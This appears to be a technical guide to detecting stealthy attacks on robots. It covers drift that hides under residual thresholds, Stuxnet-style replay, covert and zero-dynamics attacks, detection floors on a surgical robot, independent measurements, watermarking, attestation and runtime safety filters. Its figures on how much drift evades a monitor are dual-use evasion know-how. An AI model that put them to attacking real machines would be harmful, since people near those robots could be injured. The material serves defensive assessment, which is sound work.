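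With a cumulative test and a δ of 2 millimetres, an attacker can add 2 millimetres of hidden error at each reading without increasing *S*. At ten readings per second, that is 20 millimetres per second, or 1.2 metres in a minute. The hidden error after *n* readings can reach *n*δ + τ, so a cumulative threshold τ of 10 millimetres would add another 10 millimetres to the 1.2 metres.

The robot steers by the false position, so it physically moves off course by the same amount. The robot that must stay half a metre from people aims to keep one metre away, which leaves a half-metre margin. A drift of 20 millimetres per second towards a person would use up that margin in 25 seconds, and a drift of 50 millimetres per second would do so in ten. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) makes the general point that the error in a system's estimate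 of its own state can grow without bound while the residual stays within its limits.

A lower threshold slows the drift but causes more false alarms. If the normal residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the single-reading test gives these results:

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Average time between them | Hidden drift in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 97 | 37 seconds | 1.8 m |
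| 4 mm | 2.3 | 26 minutes | 2.4 m |
| 5 mm | 0.02 | 48 hours | 3.0 m |

Reducing the drift from 3 metres to 1.8 would therefore increase false alarms from one every two days to one every 37 seconds. Real residuals usually include more large values than a bell curve predicts, for example when a wheel crosses a cable, so false alarms would probably be even more frequent.

The cumulative test avoids part of this trade-off. Raising its threshold reduces false alarms and adds only a fixed amount to the hidden error, because the long-run drift depends on δ. Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a working water utility with more than 100 controllers. But δ must stay above the average size of the normal residual, which is about 0.8 millimetres in this example. An attacker who can set the readings exactly can therefore always add at least 8 millimetres of hidden error per second,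 or nearly half a metre in a minute.

The speed of the permitted drift also depends on the number of readings per second. With the same δ, a monitor taking 100 readings a second would permit drift ten times as fast as one taking 10. Multiplying δ by the reading rate gives the drift permitted per second, which is the figure to use when comparing two monitors.

Many robots use a filter that moves the estimated position only a fraction *K* of the residual towards each new reading. A steady false drift of *b* per reading then produces a residual that settles at *b*/*K*, so an alarm threshold of τ permits a drift of up to *K*τ per reading. With *K* at 0.2 and τ at 5 millimetres, the drift that can stay hidden over one minute falls from 3 metres to 60 centimetres. However, a wheel that slips by slightly more than 1 millimetre per reading would eventually trigger the alarm too, because steady slip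 produces the same residual as a steady attack.

*Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) describes a monitor that detected three common types of attack across eleven drones and ground vehicles. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020), in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, then showed that monitors of this kind could miss a deviation of more than 160 metres in a 5-kilometre drone mission. *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants* describes SAVIOR, a later detector that combined a more realistic vehicle model with a cumulative test and identified attacks that add a little error at a time. According to the drift calculation, an attacker can still avoid triggering a cumulative test by staying below its allowance.

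### Attacks that leave no residual

In the drift example, the attacker produces a residual and keeps it small. Three other kinds of attack can leave no sign in the residual, so lowering the threshold does not help against them.

In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during normal operation and plays them back while the machine does something else. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that an early version recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and repeated them in a loop during the attack. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas pressure built up in the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. The control program kept running on the old readings, and the operators' screens and any software alarms also received normal values. In *Stuxnet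 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec found the same sequence in the code, which recorded readings in one stage and replayed them in a later one. They report that the code also stopped operators from changing the valves during an attack.

Stuxnet's later attack, on the centrifuges' speed, suspended the normal control program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped changing. Since the centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, the frozen values looked right even as the software drove the centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute up to 84,600 and, in another run, down to 120. Langner points out that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. Many accounts attribute the replay to this attack, which Langner calls a common misconception.

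It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did, and McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the early version succeeded. But the code is firm evidence that someone built a replay attack to use against a real plant. A robot that repeats the same movement all day is vulnerable to the same attack, because readings from an earlier cycle fit the current commands. False readings would stand out if they stayed frozen while the arm moved, or if they replayed an earlier cycle on a robot whose task keeps changing.

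In a covert attack, the attacker changes the robot's motion and removes the effect from the readings. If a false command moves an arm 10 millimetres to the left, the attacker shifts the reported position 10 millimetres to the right, so the monitor receives exactly the reading it predicted. *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks* (Ueda and Blevins, 2024) demonstrated an attack of this general type on a real six-joint FANUC arm, where the visible error was similar to that in normal operation.

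A zero-dynamics attack exploits a movement that the available sensors do not register, so their readings can remain genuine. For example, a trolley might balance a weight on top of a pole one metre long, with a sensor that measures only the trolley's position. If the pole leans slightly, a false motor command can hold the trolley still while the pole falls. Once the fall is under way, the lean doubles roughly every 0.2 seconds, but the sensor reports a motionless trolley, just as it would if the pole were upright. Adding a sensor for the pole's angle would reveal the fall, unless the attacker can falsify that sensor's readings too.

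Most of the experimental evidence for zero-dynamics attacks comes from machines other than robots. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) illustrated them on four connected water tanks in a laboratory, and *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) tested a defence on a simulated version of such a system. An engineer would have to check a particular robot's equations to see whether it has a hidden movement that matters.

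### When an attack is undetectable

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an exact condition that covers all three kinds of attack. An attack *u* is undetectable if and only if there are two starting states, *x*₁ and *x*₂, for which

*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t* ≥ 0.

Here *y* stands for all the readings that reach the monitor. The left side gives the readings when the system starts in state *x*₁ and is under attack, and the right side gives them when it starts in state *x*₂ with no attack. If the two sides always match, the attack produces exactly the same data as some normal operation, so no analysis of that data can tell the two apart. In the trolley example, *x*₁ is the leaning pole and *x*₂ the upright one.

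The result applies to linear systems, in which the effects of two causes add up, and whose equations do not change over time. For such a system, checking the condition means checking whether an attack can produce movement that registers as zero on every sensor. The result also assumes that the equations have a unique solution, that the starting state is consistent with them, and that the attack varies smoothly. The monitor has the equations and always gives the same output for the same data. The attacker knows the equations and the system's full state at every moment, and has unlimited computing power.

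The effect of turning one joint of a robot arm depends on the position of the others, so the arm is not a linear system. A linear model can describe small movements around one posture fairly well, but an engineer would have to repeat the analysis for several postures and treat the answer as approximate.

Pasqualetti and colleagues show that if an undetectable attack exists without noise, one also exists with noise. The reverse does not hold, because noise can hide an attack that the monitor would otherwise detect.

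Test signals help only against some attacks. A defender can add a small random movement to the robot's commands and check that the movement appears in the sensor readings. This exposes an attacker who replays old readings, because the recording does not contain the new movement. A covert attacker removes only the effect of the attack from the readings, so the random movement still appears as expected. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, against the worst-case attacker, a monitor that adds test signals detects no more than one that only observes the system over time.

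Few real attackers would know a robot's equations, its exact state and its monitor's settings. Milošević and colleagues argue that simpler attacks are more likely, and that judging a system against a single powerful attacker can give a biased picture of its weaknesses. The worst case is still useful because the protection it describes does not depend on keeping the monitor's design secret. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026), which proposes a defence, also assumes that the attacker knows the controller and the alarm threshold. Some attacks need less knowledge than the worst case assumes. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* shows that an attacker can choose the most harmful hidden constant offset without a perfect model of the system.

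The condition also depends on which data the attacker can change. An independent measurement adds a reading to *y* that the attacker would have to falsify too. For example, *ViSTR-GP* (2025) compares the joint angles a robot reports with angles inferred from camera images.

### Detection floors on a surgical robot

Applying these ideas to a real robot gives a detection floor, the smallest deviation that a monitor can detect under a stated criterion. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* measured these floors for the type of surgical robot involved in the 2016 attack on motor commands. The researchers took 1 millimetre at the instrument tip as the largest clinically acceptable deviation.

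The researchers used a public set of recordings from the physical robot, which include readings from accurate external encoders. All the recordings show normal operation, so the researchers added the false data afterwards by calculation. To check that their detector was responding to the false data and not to some side effect of the method, they tested it with the size of the change set to zero, with the original values restored, and with the labels shuffled. The detector did no better than chance in any of these tests.

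The study considered three injection points: the desired position of the arm, the torque command to the motors and the joint position that the robot reports back. At each point it compared two simple residuals. One is the difference between desired and reported position, after a correction for the arm's normal lag. The other is the difference between the reported movement and the movement that the motor torque should have produced. The floors, measured at the tip of the instrument, depended strongly on the combination:

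| Injection point | Desired against reported position | Torque against reported movement |
|---|---|---|
| Desired position | 2.85 mm | Not detected |
| Motor torque | 0.53 mm | Not detected |
| Reported joint position | 1.35 mm | 0.81 mm |

The 2.85-millimetre floor is high because the arm follows a false target accurately, leaving only a brief mismatch. A more responsive arm would make this attack harder to detect. The second residual does not reveal false torque commands because the arm's actual motion matches the altered torque.

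The researchers also trained a small neural network on 19 signals from the robot to score how suspicious each 227-millisecond window of data looks. They tested it on three patterns of false data in the reported joint position: a step, which appears all at once; a ramp, which grows evenly across the window; and noise, which varies at random around zero. The smallest errors it could detect were 0.14 millimetres for a step, 0.03 millimetres for noise and 1.30 millimetres for a ramp. The monitor could therefore detect a sudden error at about a seventh of the clinical tolerance, but an error that grew across the window could exceed the tolerance before being detected.

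Slower changes are even harder to detect. By the study's formula, the window-based detector misses any steady change slower than about 0.77 degrees per second. With the same conversion, that is about 5.7 millimetres per second at the tip, so the error could grow to more than five times the clinical tolerance in one second.

Some slow errors arise without an attack. Under a 500-gram load, the robot's cables stretched over six hours, causing the reported angle of one joint to drift by 0.8 degrees from the external encoder's reading. The researchers added a slower test that compares this drift with the readings of two motors that share a cable. The test could resolve a difference of 0.65 millimetres over a session, but it needs the external encoder, and an attacker can evade it by falsifying both measurements consistently.

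### Why a low floor may not give a usable alarm

Each floor for RAVEN II is the smallest deviation at which the detector has a 90% chance of giving a random window with false data a higher score than a random window without it. This criterion doesn't involve an alarm threshold. It allows a fair comparison of detectors, but an operating theatre needs an alarm that sounds at a particular score.

Suppose 5% of normal windows score higher than every window with false data, and the other 95% score lower. The chance of ranking a random pair correctly is then 95%, which comfortably meets the criterion. But the detector cannot catch any attack without also raising an alarm for that 5% of normal windows.

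For a given false-positive rate, the number of false alarms depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. With windows of 227 milliseconds, it makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so the 5% rate in this example would produce roughly 790 false alarms an hour. Even a 1% rate would produce about 158, or one every 23 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.006%.

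For every false-alarm budget that their test data allowed them to estimate, the researchers found no usable minimum detectable error in the reported joint position, whether the attack was a step, a ramp or noise. A few windows of normal data scored so high that they pushed the alarm threshold above the attacks' scores. The 0.14-millimetre figure therefore describes how well the detector ranks suspicious data, and a hospital could not treat it as the error at which an alarm would sound.

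Requiring several high scores in a row before an alarm reduces false alarms, but less than it would if high scores were independent, because unusual movements often last longer than one window. If 1% of normal windows score too high and they occur independently, three in a row would happen about once every 63 hours. If each high score instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the monitor would meet the three-in-a-row condition about 100 times an hour. The rule also delays the alarm to roughly 0.7 seconds after the false data begins.

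The study has several limitations. The researchers used a model of the arm to calculate the effect of false commands, because no recording shows how the arm would have responded. The floors for desired position and motor torque are therefore less certain than those for reported joint position, which the researchers could edit directly in the recordings. A surgeon controlled the robot in all the recordings, so the results may not apply to an autonomous robot. The slow test covered only one joint and had six data points per session, three of which were used to fit the test. The result under an alarm budget comes from one detector and one set of recordings, so a better detector might have a usable floor.

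Even so, the study gives an assessor a good reason to reject a detection figure that comes without a false-alarm rate. Operators decide how many false alarms they can accept, and the assessor should set the threshold to stay within that limit before measuring the floor. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the time between false alarms rather than a percentage, because a percentage means little without knowing how many decisions the monitor makes.

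Checking that a monitor stays within its false-alarm limit requires a long recording of normal work, separate from the data used to set the threshold. If false alarms occur at random, an assessor needs about 24 hours without one to show with 95% confidence that they average no more than one per eight-hour shift. The recording should include the loads, speeds and floor surfaces that the robot will meet in use, because a monitor tuned on an empty floor may raise many false alarms on a busy one.

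### Looking for the worst case

Altering readings at random is an easy way to test a monitor, but it can overstate how well the monitor detects attacks. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) examined a detector for a hydraulic system that flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single sensor, with false positives in 3.18% of normal cases. The paper then examined combinations of one to four sensors and the tasks that depend on them. In 64.7% of these cases, an attacker could affect the task by making small changes to the sensors together, while leaving the residual almost unchanged.

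The blind spots came partly from compressing the detector's residual to eight numbers. In the study's set-up, an attacker could adjust two settings for each sensor, so controlling four sensors gave eight settings, as many as the numbers the attacker had to satisfy. With the full residual of 85 numbers, no blind spots remained among the combinations tested. An engineer who simplifies a monitor to make it faster should therefore search for blind spots again.

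The assessor can start with the channels that share a computer or a cable. For each group, the assessor keeps the alarm threshold fixed and searches in simulation for the false data that moves the robot furthest without triggering an alarm. The search should cover the whole task, since a drift that is harmless in an open corridor may be dangerous beside a workbench.

The result can then go into the separation formula. Suppose the search finds a hidden drift of 20 millimetres per second, and the robot goes five seconds between trustworthy checks of its position. The position could be wrong by 10 centimetres, so the distance from people must grow by the same amount. If the robot goes a minute between checks, the extra distance is 1.2 metres, which may be more than the workplace has room for.

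## Checking the motion against independent measurements

A hidden drift of 20 millimetres per second, as in the cumulative-test example, can add to a robot's position error only until a trustworthy measurement corrects it. Suppose a separate device, such as an overhead camera, measures the position every *T* seconds, and the robot replaces its own estimate with this position fix. If the fix can be wrong by *e* and the hidden drift is *v*, the error just before the next fix is at most

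*E* = *e* + *vT*.

If the position error grows by 2 centimetres a second between fixes, a fix every 10 seconds limits it to 20 centimetres plus the fix's own error, and a fix every second limits it to 2 centimetres plus that error. With fixes accurate to 3 centimetres, the totals are 23 and 5 centimetres. Ten fixes a second would lower the total only to 3.2 centimetres, so beyond a certain point a more accurate fix helps more than a more frequent one. An engineer can also start from the error that the separation distance allows for and calculate how often fixes are needed. If the allowance is 10 centimetres, the fixes can be at most (10 − 3) / 2 = 3.5 seconds apart.

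*T* has to be the longest gap between fixes, not the average. If a forklift truck blocks the camera's view and 15 seconds pass without a fix, the drift alone can reach 30 centimetres. The value of *e* has to include any uncorrected delay, because a fix that is a tenth of a second old is wrong by 10 centimetres on a robot moving at one metre per second.

The formula also applies only if each fix corrects the estimate. Some systems only compare the fix with the estimate and raise an alarm when they differ by more than a tolerance *m*. An attacker can then keep the error just within the tolerance indefinitely, and the cap becomes *m* + *e* + *vT*. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres and a fix every second, the cap is 10 centimetres instead of 5.

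### What makes a measurement independent

These caps hold only if an attacker who falsifies the robot's own readings cannot also falsify the fix. An independent measurement therefore needs not just its own sensor but also its own signal path, computer, software, calibration data and credentials (the passwords and keys that permit changes).

If two cameras share a driver, an attacker who alters it can delay both sets of images by 0.2 seconds, and the positions they give for a person will still match. A shared clock causes a similar problem. If two sensors take the time from the same server and an attacker sets it 0.2 seconds ahead, both sensors timestamp their readings 0.2 seconds too late. On a robot moving at one metre per second, both positions are then wrong by the same 20 centimetres, so comparing them does not reveal the error. If both sensors send unauthenticated messages through one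 network switch, an attacker who controls the switch can alter them all.

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains why voting among sensors does not solve this. If an attacker makes two of three sensors report the same false position, the vote rejects the one true reading. The paper's monitor instead predicts where the commands should have taken the robot and compares each sensor with that prediction. In 20 experiments on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, the average rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both below 1%, and the average detection delay was at most 0.40 seconds, provided that at least one of the three sensors was sound. But the paper assumes that each sensor's software runs in isolation and that the planner, which contains the monitor, is secure. On a robot whose sensors share one computer,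 an assessor would have to prove that the sensors' software is isolated before relying on the result.

A short procedure can find shared dependencies:

1. Choose one quantity, such as the position of the gripper, and trace both measurements of it from the physical movement to the comparison.
2. For each path, list the sensor, cables, power supply, driver, computer, clock, network, accounts, update service and calibration files. Mark everything that appears on both lists.
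3. For each marked item, ask whether someone who controlled it could make both measurements wrong by the same amount. A shared power supply can usually only silence them, but a shared driver can make them agree on a false value.
4. On an isolated robot with nobody in reach, introduce a known delay or offset at each marked item and compare the result with a tape measure. If the two measurements still agree, they are not independent at that point.
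5. Repeat the exercise for the computer that compares the measurements and for the line that carries its alarm.

### What each method observes

The main options differ in what they measure and in what an attacker must control to hide a deviation:

| Method | What it observes | What an attacker must control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside camera** | Where the robot is in the room | The robot's position reports, plus the camera's images or the scene in front of it | Blocked views and calibration |
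| **External encoders** | The angle of each joint after the gears or cables | Both the built-in and the external readings | No sign of a bent tool or a shifted base |
| **Motor current or torque** | How hard the motors are working | Position reports and current readings, altered to match | Loads, friction and wear also change the current |
| **Monitor in protected hardware** | Only the data that reaches it | The data before it reaches the monitor, or the protected hardware itself | No new measurement |
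| **Small test signal in the commands** | Whether the readings respond to a secret movement | The secret, or live readings that the attacker can alter without removing the response | Disturbed motion and false alarms |

An encoder on the joint itself can reveal errors that an encoder on the motor misses. The external encoders in the RAVEN II recordings produce 80,000 pulses per turn, or one every 0.0045 degrees. Over six hours, they revealed the 0.8-degree drift from stretching cables, or about 6 millimetres at the instrument tip. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* reports that a monitor comparing torque with reported movement showed no significant change during that time. An assessor who finds a mismatch between the two encoders still has to work out whether wear or tampering caused it.

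Motor current is a weaker guide to position. The torque needed to hold up a straight arm varies with the cosine of its angle above the horizontal, so raising a horizontal arm by five degrees changes the torque by only about 0.4%, and picking up a slightly heavier box can change it more. Current is more useful for detecting sudden unexplained effort caused by, for example, a collision or a violent false command. The reading should come from a separate sensor on the motor cable, because a compromised motor drive can report a false current.

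Sound can provide a rough check on a robot's movements without any connection to the robot. In *WaveVerif*, Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) placed a phone 30 centimetres to one metre from a small desktop arm and trained software to recognise the arm's movements from their sound. The software identified individual movements with over 80% accuracy under baseline conditions. This method might reveal that an arm is packing when it should be still, but it doesn't give the arm's position, which is needed to check a safety limit. An error rate of up to one in five is also too high for an automatic stop.

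### A camera outside the robot's control

*ViSTR-GP* tested the camera method on a six-joint Yaskawa arm that assembled a model rocket in a laboratory. An overhead camera took 30 images a second. Software separated the arm's outline from the background and converted it into six joint angles, which the monitor compared with the encoder readings. The researchers fitted the system to ten normal cycles of about 21 seconds each. They then made the gripper go 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres too low while the monitor received encoder readings from a normal cycle. They ran each version three times.

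The monitor raised alarms at all four displacements. Even at 0.2 and 0.5 centimetres, it did so almost immediately after the attack began, although the paper plots the delays without giving numbers. The camera's angle estimates had a typical error of 2.8 degrees, which is about 2.4 centimetres at half a metre from a joint. The monitor can detect deviations smaller than this because the camera's errors follow a similar pattern in every cycle, and it learns the pattern. The 0.2-centimetre result therefore applies to an arm that repeats one task. If the task kept changing, the deviation would probably have to be much larger to trigger an alarm.

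The false-alarm rate also limits the usefulness of the result. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.5% of normal images would trigger an alarm. At 30 images a second, that is 540 false alarms an hour, or about three in every normal cycle. A false alarm would occur every 6.7 seconds on average, so a detection delay means little unless it is well below that. The researchers chose the threshold using the same normal cycles they had used to fit the system, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on new cycles. A factory would need a much stricter threshold, which would increase the smallest displacement the system could detect.

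The study does not report how large a deviation could go undetected. It tested four fixed displacements, all of which the monitor detected, but did not search for a slow drift that could stay hidden.

The method assumes that nobody can tamper with the camera. A less obvious weakness is the calibration, because the software learned to convert outlines into angles by matching images with the encoders' readings. If one encoder had already read two degrees too high during those ten cycles, the camera software would have learned the same error, and its angles would have matched the encoder's from then on. An error of two degrees shifts a point 70 centimetres from the joint by 2.4 centimetres. An assessor can prevent this by placing the arm at several positions measured with a separate instrument and storing the calibration where the robot's maintenance account cannot change it.

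### A monitor in a protected part of the processor

*Janus* (Longari, Jannone and colleagues) protects the comparison instead of adding a sensor. Its monitor runs on the robot controller's own processor but uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm chips that divides the processor into a normal part and a protected part. Software in the normal part cannot read or change the protected part's memory, so an attacker who takes over the control program cannot simply switch off the monitor. A timer that the control program cannot block starts the monitor at regular intervals.

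The monitor is a state observer, which is software that uses a model of the robot to calculate something the sensors do not measure directly. Here it calculates unexplained torque, meaning any torque that the commands, gravity and the arm's own motion do not account for. For a single joint, the residual *r* follows the unexplained torque *u* according to

d*r*/d*t* = *K*(*u* − *r*),

where *K* sets the speed of the response. If *K* is 10 per second and an unexplained torque suddenly appears, *r* reaches 63% of it after 0.1 seconds and 95% after 0.3 seconds. A larger *K* gives a faster response but lets through more noise.

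The researchers simulated attacks on a two-joint arm with one-metre links as it followed four paths for ten seconds each, and tried three versions of the alarm test on each path. When they added noise or a fixed offset to the position readings, the monitor raised an alarm within 0.08 seconds, before the arm had strayed by more than 2.3 millimetres. When they replaced the motor torque with a constant value, the monitor took between 0.09 and 0.39 seconds to detect the attack, and the arm strayed by up to 52 millimetres.

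Offsets that grew steadily were much harder to detect because they produced only a small, constant residual. The monitor missed them in 14 of 24 combinations of drift speed, path and alarm test, and in the worst case the arm strayed by 281 millimetres without an alarm. Beside a person, that would use up more than half of a half-metre safety margin in ten seconds. Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks pose a limited threat of physical damage, which may be true for a robot inside a cage.

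None of the normal runs caused a false alarm, but the researchers had chosen the thresholds to ensure this, so the result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in a month of factory work. They also compared measured and simulated torque on a real six-motor arm in normal use, and the residuals were about a thousandth of the thresholds. This is encouraging, but they did not attack the real arm. On a real development board, each check took 1.4 milliseconds, so a controller that runs every millisecond could not complete a check in every cycle.

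The design assumes that the sensors, the motors and the higher-level controller that sets the arm's targets are all sound. If false readings enter before the protected part, the monitor will treat them as genuine. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. It used protected hardware to check a vehicle's braking controller, but assumed that sensor data arriving over the vehicle's network was genuine. It recommends keeping the protected program small, because moving the whole controller into it would give an attacker more code to search for flaws.

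### A secret test signal

Engineers call the random test movement described earlier "physical watermarking". A stronger signal exposes a replay sooner. Suppose the normal residual has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the signal moves the arm with a standard deviation of *w*. During a replay, the variance of the residual rises from 1 to 1 + 2*w*², because the readings contain the old signal and lack the new one. If *w* is 0.5 millimetres, the variance rises by 50%, and about 72 independent readings are enough to distinguish the change from chance (at three standard errors). At 30 readings a second, that takes 2.4 seconds. If *w* is only 0.1 millimetres, the variance rises by 2%, and the same test needs 45,000 readings, or 25 minutes.

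Experiments on wheeled robots showed early on that watermarking works outside simulation. In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), a watermark on a Segway robot greatly improved detection of an attack that ordinary monitors had missed, with an imperceptible loss of performance. *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) reports that the method detected replay attacks on a one-tenth-scale rover travelling at up to 1.8 metres per second.

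*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) keeps the signal weak in normal operation and strengthens it when the monitor detects signs of an attack. On a real stepper motor, the monitor identified a replay with certainty within five samples. A single motor is much simpler than an arm, though, and the method uses extra energy and reduces accuracy. In sensitivity tests, cutting the maximum signal strength to a quarter reduced the loss of control performance by about 60% but lengthened the average detection delay from about one step to about 16.

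The 2026 evidence for a whole arm comes from simulation. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a UR5 arm that reached for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker replayed old camera images. With the test signal, the monitor detected the replay in 29 of 30 runs without a premature alarm, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. Without the signal, it detected none. The monitor also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 normal runs.

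The 1.23-second delay is a serious limitation near people, because someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about two metres in that time. The study also assumes that the arm's joint readings are genuine and that the attacker cannot observe the signal. An attacker with access to the computer that generates the signal could read it, so the generator belongs in separate or protected hardware. Even a secret signal does not expose the covert attack described earlier.

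### What software attestation proves

Software attestation checks the robot's programs rather than its motion. Protected hardware in the robot computes a digital fingerprint of the installed programs and signs it with a secret key. A remote computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. A match is good evidence that the robot loaded the approved code, but it doesn't show that the code is receiving true data or that the robot is where it reports being.

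Approved code can also misbehave after it has loaded. *CyFence* points out that secure boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up, does not prevent an attacker from exploiting a memory flaw while the program is running. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) used one compromised software layer on a real Franka arm to falsify both the joint readings and a final camera image, while the official robot software stayed unmodified and its messages passed authentication. The joint readings and camera image were not independent sources because both passed through the compromised layer, and the party checking the arm's work had no sensor of its own.

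Shen and colleagues recommend that a secure chip at the sensor sign each reading, together with a counter, as soon as the sensor takes it. This would prevent software further along the path from forging readings or reusing old ones, but it would not help against a misleading scene or a physical signal that disturbs the sensor. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, similarly lists attestation as a defence against altered firmware, and lists redundant sensors and cross-checks between different types of sensor as defences against deception.

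Attestation is still useful alongside an independent measurement because it can show that the monitor itself is the approved version. Without attestation, an assessor would have to assume this.

### Cost, blocked views and the attacker who controls both sources

A fixed camera suits an arm that stays in one cell. A mobile robot needs coverage wherever it goes, so a 50 by 100 metre warehouse would need 50 cameras if each covered 10 by 10 metres. Floor markers may be cheaper there, but each shows the robot's position only when the robot passes over it, and someone could move or copy a marker. An arm with six joints needs six external encoders, each with its own cable and calibration. A protected monitor needs no new sensor if the processor already has the feature that protects it, but an engineer has to build and maintain an accurate model of the robot.

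According to *ViSTR-GP*, staff must outline the arm and calibrate the system again after a major change in the camera's position or lens, and long obstructions make the system's estimates less accurate. A second camera at another angle helps when the first one's view is blocked, provided the two don't share a driver. The system also needs a rule for periods without a usable image, because if it treats a blocked view as agreement, an attacker can defeat the check by blocking the camera.

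An attacker who controls both sources can make them agree. The RAVEN II check, for example, fails when someone edits two channels consistently. This is harder to do when the two sources rely on different physical principles. Someone who has falsified an arm's encoder readings over the network would also have to produce convincing camera images of the arm somewhere it isn't, in real time, on a computer that the first break-in did not reach. A third measurement adds difficulty only if it travels by a separate path.

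For each check, an assessor can record the smallest set of components an attacker would have to control to defeat it. If a camera and an encoder use separate paths, that set seems to contain two components. But if the robot's main computer compares their readings, an attacker who controls that computer can ignore a mismatch, so the set contains only the main computer. If the camera's computer runs the comparison instead and has its own line to the robot's stop circuit, an attacker can no longer defeat the check by controlling the main computer alone.

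## Deciding what the robot does when a limit is threatened

A monitor with its own connection to the stop circuit can halt a robot, but it has to act early enough, and halting is not always the safest response. In the wider approach, which engineers call runtime assurance, a simple, well-tested mechanism checks the main controller's commands while the robot works and replaces or adjusts any that would break a safety limit.

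*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in May 2016, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. It did this without any information about why the jet was diving. This kind of system also suits robots that run on AI models, because engineers can verify the rescue mechanism without verifying the model.

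The mechanism has to act before the robot reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. Runtime assurance therefore keeps the robot within a smaller set of states from which it can still avoid breaking the limit.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture has a main controller that performs well, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which amounts to this:

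- If the main controller's command would keep the robot in *R* for the next time step, carry it out.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's command.

Here *R* is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the robot safe. For a delivery robot, the backup might slowly follow a fixed path. Engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. The main controller can then be an uncertified AI model.

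If engineers make *R* too large, the backup takes over too late, and if they make it too small, the robot keeps switching needlessly to the slower controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by calculating safe regions in advance and combining them to suit the robot's current situation. They tested the method in simulation and on a real wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The architecture kept the robot safe when they introduced faults, but an attacker, unlike a fault, can adapt to the decision module.

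### Control barrier functions

A safety filter can adjust a command instead of switching controllers. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive while the robot is inside its safe set and zero at the edge. The filter chooses the command closest to the original one that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant (the general theory also allows other increasing functions of *h*). The inequality lets the robot approach the edge only at a rate proportional to the remaining margin. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it can never fall below *h*₀e^(−αt), which is always positive, so the robot never crosses the edge.

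Take the mobile robot that must stay half a metre from people, and suppose the person is standing still. If *d* is the distance between them, then *h* = *d* − 0.5. Driving straight at the person at speed *v* reduces *h* at the same rate, so the inequality becomes

*v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.5).

With α set to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second from 1.5 metres away and up to 0.25 metres per second from 0.75 metres away. At 0.5 metres it must stop. Starting from 1.0 metre per second, it never has to brake harder than 1 metre per second squared. This braking limit matters because the guarantee holds only if the robot can always carry out a command that satisfies the inequality.

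Jäger and colleagues argue that such filters can switch on and off rapidly near the limit, which wears out the motors, and that the calculation may take too long on some robots. Simplex needs less calculation but intervenes more abruptly.

### When the filter receives the same false position

Both designs depend on the robot's estimate of its own state. Suppose an attacker adds 40 centimetres to the measured distance. The filter stops the robot when the measurement reaches half a metre, but the person is then only 10 centimetres away. The filter has calculated *h* as zero or positive throughout, so its log records the robot as staying inside the safe set.

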